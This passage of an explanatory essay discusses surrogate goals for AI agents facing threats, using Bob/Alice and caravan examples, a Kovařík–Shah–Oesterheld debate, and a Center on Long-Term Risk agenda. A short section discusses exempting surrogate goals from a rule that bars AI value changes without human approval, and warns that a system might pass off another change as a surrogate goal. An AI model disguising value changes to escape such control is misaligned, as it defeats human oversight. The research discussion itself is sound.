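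Alice and Bob can have the same problem. Suppose Bob can replace his usual agent with one that gives in only three times in ten, whichever threat Alice makes. As before, Alice demands $300, carrying out either threat costs her $100, and the ads would cost Bob $1,000.

| Bob's agent | Bob's expected loss if Alice threatens the ads | His expected loss if she threatens to burn money | Alice's expected gain from either threat |
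|---|---|---|---|
| Usual agent, gives in 40% of the time | $720 | $120 | $60 |
| Tougher agent, gives in 30% of the time | $790 | $90 | $20 |

The tougher agent would cost Bob $70 more if he expects Alice to threaten the ads, but would save him $30 if he expects her to threaten to burn money. Insurers call this moral hazard, where people take more risks when they won't bear the full cost if things go wrong.

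The surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for either agent. But the guarantee only compares an agent that has the surrogate goal with the same agent without it. Bob can still switch agents because he expects to use the goal, and the switch costs Alice $40.

Alice would find it hard to detect Bob's choice of a tougher agent by testing the agent, because it treats both threats exactly alike. She would have to know that Bob would have hired a softer agent if surrogate goals didn't exist. If she does find out, she has a reason to punish him, which she didn't have when the scheme left her $60 unchanged.

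### Can a caravan promise not to toughen up?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Kovařík was treating the scheme as an agreement between two sides, although one side can adopt it alone. A caravan can announce that anyone hit by a toy bullet will play dead until the robbery is over, and that the guards will be as likely to resist toy guns as real ones. Bandits who would rather not murder anyone may as well switch to toy guns, and the caravan is no worse off if they don't.

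Kovařík agreed that a caravan could usefully make such a commitment alone, but said that it would still have a reason to become more resistant before meeting the bandits. Shah answered that the point was to commit to not doing this, and then keep the commitment. An AI system that abandoned the plan as soon as it saw a small advantage in doing so would be badly designed.

Shah compared the situation to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Once the boxes are in front of you, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty. He asked whether Kovařík would also object to taking only the closed box, since that too means passing up an available gain.

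Kovařík didn't dispute that such an AI would be badly designed. He said he was worried about a world where many people and companies use AI agents that deal with one another repeatedly. In that world, a company that resisted using tougher agents would lose out to competitors that used them. Shah had been thinking of a single, dominant AI system, which has no such competitors.

Shah thought that a caravan could build a reputation as the one that uses the scheme, even if it had competitors. Bandits would then bring toy guns when they attacked it and real guns when they attacked the others. On Kovařík's figures, a caravan that gives in would make $4 while its rivals made $3, so it would profit from being honest.

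But bandits who know that a caravan uses the scheme may still not know how tough its guards have become. Kovařík pointed out that these are separate facts. A caravan can keep its promise to treat toy guns like real ones and still have hired guards who resist both. As long as the bandits keep bringing toys, such a caravan makes $9, more than twice as much as an honest caravan.

This led Shah to distinguish between two promises. The weaker one is to respond to toy guns just as you respond to real ones. The stronger one is to work out how you would respond if bandits had only real guns, and to stick to that when they bring toys. The caravan with tough new guards keeps the weaker promise but breaks the stronger one. Shah said he had meant the stronger promise all along, and that bandits should switch to toys only for a caravan that makes that promise.

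Kovařík accepted the distinction and said it was exactly where they differed. He could see how to make the weaker promise, but had "no clue" how to make the stronger one. If toy guns have been in use for years, a world without them would have a different history. The merchants might have hired different guards for other reasons, or gone out of business. It might not be clear who "you" are in such a world. He thought an AI system with no serious rivals might be able to make the stronger promise. Shah agreed with all of this.

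Kovařík and Shah now agree on what the caravan has to promise, but they still disagree about how often anyone can make that promise believable. Kovařík expects the scheme to fail in more settings than people might at first think. Shah agrees that using it in the real world will be tricky, but he doesn't consider this an objection to the idea, just as the unreliability of some predictors isn't an objection to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

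Shah's position is stronger on whether surrogate goals can work at all, and Kovařík's is stronger on whether ordinary competing firms could rely on them. Kovařík's evolutionary version doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly. However, it assumes that bandits never learn anything about the caravans they meet, and real extortionists often do some research on their targets.

### Leaving the decisions to the agent

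Oesterheld replied that he, Conitzer and Baumann already knew that the principals must keep their other decisions the same and convince others that they have. He agreed that this could be a problem. Suppose, for example, that he planned to hand his resources to an AI system in 20 years. If he made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew he would be using surrogate goals, such as how to train his AI systems, the scheme might not work as intended.

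But he thought the problem would often be manageable. Someone who changes her own goals immediately will make all her later decisions with the new goals, so she never has a chance to exploit the fact that the threats are harmless. Similarly, if an agent makes every relevant decision, only the agent has to behave as it would in a world without the scheme. And if the scheme applies to one isolated dispute, there are few earlier decisions for it to distort.

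In his example of the lawyers and the water guns, the clients are the principals, and they still choose their lawyers. A client who knows which lawyers are aggressive might pick one of them, since a clash can no longer do him real harm. Oesterheld replied that the client might just use his regular lawyer, and that it probably isn't easy to tell how aggressive different lawyers are.

Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize. The market might also select for aggression by rewarding lawyers who happen to be aggressive. But he agreed that the scheme is more likely to work in a one-off dispute, because such pressures have had less time to build up.

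Kovařík also suggested that people could design agents that commit not to change their policy for a certain period, or compensate the side that loses when the other gets tougher. In the forest, a merchant whose guards resist toy guns could pay the bandits $4.50 of his $9. He would then have $4.50 and they would have $3.50, so both would do better than with real guns. But Kovařík left the details open, and a merchant who pays people for attacking him with toy guns can expect more attackers.

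### Why the surrogate goal should come first

The order in which Bob makes his decisions can remove some of the temptation. Suppose he first decides how stubborn his agent should be and then gives it the surrogate goal. He makes the first decision knowing that the threats will be harmless to him, so he prefers the tougher agent, with an expected loss of $90 instead of $120.

Now suppose that Bob gives the agent the surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how stubborn to be. The agent minds the burning as much as $1,000 of damage to Bob's business. By its own values, giving in only three times in ten would raise the expected loss from $720 to $790, just as it would if Alice were threatening the ads. The agent therefore has no more reason to become more stubborn than it would without the scheme.

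In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if people adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It cites Oesterheld, who had also written that the surrogate goal should come first. The order matters because a principal who has already adopted the goal has a stake in the threats when deciding how hard to bargain, while one who sets a bargaining position first has nothing to lose.

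Even with the order right, Bob could still shop around for an agent he expects to be stubborn and then let it "decide" for itself. The Center lists as an open question which bargaining decisions people would have to leave to AI systems with surrogate goals. Choosing the system can't be one of them, unless Bob leaves that choice to another agent that already has a surrogate goal.

Other early commitments can also rule out a surrogate goal altogether. The Center gives the example of AI developers who, to keep their system under control, strictly forbid it to change its values without human approval, without having thought much about surrogate goals. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the change. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of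 the system pursuing the wrong goals. That seems optimistic, because the developers would have to be sure that the system couldn't pass off some other change as a surrogate goal or misjudge whether it could reach anyone.

The Center also worries about AI systems that commit too hastily. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. They would then have locked in demands that can't both be met.

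### Checking what would have happened otherwise

Alice's remaining worry is about a counterfactual world in which Bob never expected to use a surrogate goal. The Center distinguishes two questions she might ask about it.

The Center uses "participation independence" to mean that Bob's bargaining position would have been the same if she had refused to take part in the scheme. It uses "foreknowledge independence", a working name, to mean that his position would have been the same if he had known, before settling on it, that she wouldn't take part.

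A negotiator can pass the first test and fail the second. In the Center's example, the negotiator demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme, but he would have demanded only 50% if he had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Similarly, the merchant's tough guards resist real guns too, so the bandits gain nothing by refusing to use toys. But he would never have hired those guards if he had expected real guns.

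Participation independence is easier to check when agents can read each other's programs. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, anyone who reads a renegotiating program can see its default, which is what it would have done if she had refused to renegotiate. The Center calls this kind of check verifying counterfactual behavior and says it is important in this model. Without it, a player might worry that the other side will respond to an offer of compromise by bargaining harder.

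But reading the program doesn't settle whether foreknowledge affected the default. The author may have made the default more aggressive because they expected renegotiation to prevent the worst outcomes, and the code may not show what they would have written otherwise.

It isn't clear whether Alice needs to know if expecting the scheme changes what the principal does beforehand. In the model, where players choose their programs simultaneously, participation independence is enough for each to prefer the scheme, given certain beliefs about how the others will respond. The Center admits that the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider the condition important.

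One reason to want Bob to keep the agent he would have hired without the scheme is that the scheme then does no harm if Alice ignores it. If he hires a tougher agent because he expects Alice to threaten to burn money, and she threatens the ads after all, he expects to lose $790 instead of $720, and Alice is more likely to end up running them. The case for requiring him to keep his usual agent is also stronger when Alice can refuse to deal with him or can punish him, because she then compares her $20 with the $60 she would have made in a world without surrogate goals.

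With full delegation, which the Center hopes could serve as proof, Alice would not have to answer this hypothetical question. She would only have to verify that the agent had acquired the goal before it made its bargaining decisions, which she might be able to do from records.

Bob could help by keeping an agent he had hired before he heard of surrogate goals, or by using a standard agent whose responses to ordinary threats were on record before the goal became available. Alice could then compare the agent's present behavior with the record. The comparison would become less useful over the years, since Bob might have had good reasons to change agents anyway.

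If she has no such record, she may judge Bob by whether he uses a scheme like this at all. The Center notes that agents might base their demands on that instead of on the details of how the other side bargains. If most people with surrogate goals had hired tougher agents, Alice might assume that Bob had too and stop trusting him, even if he had kept the same agent for 20 years.
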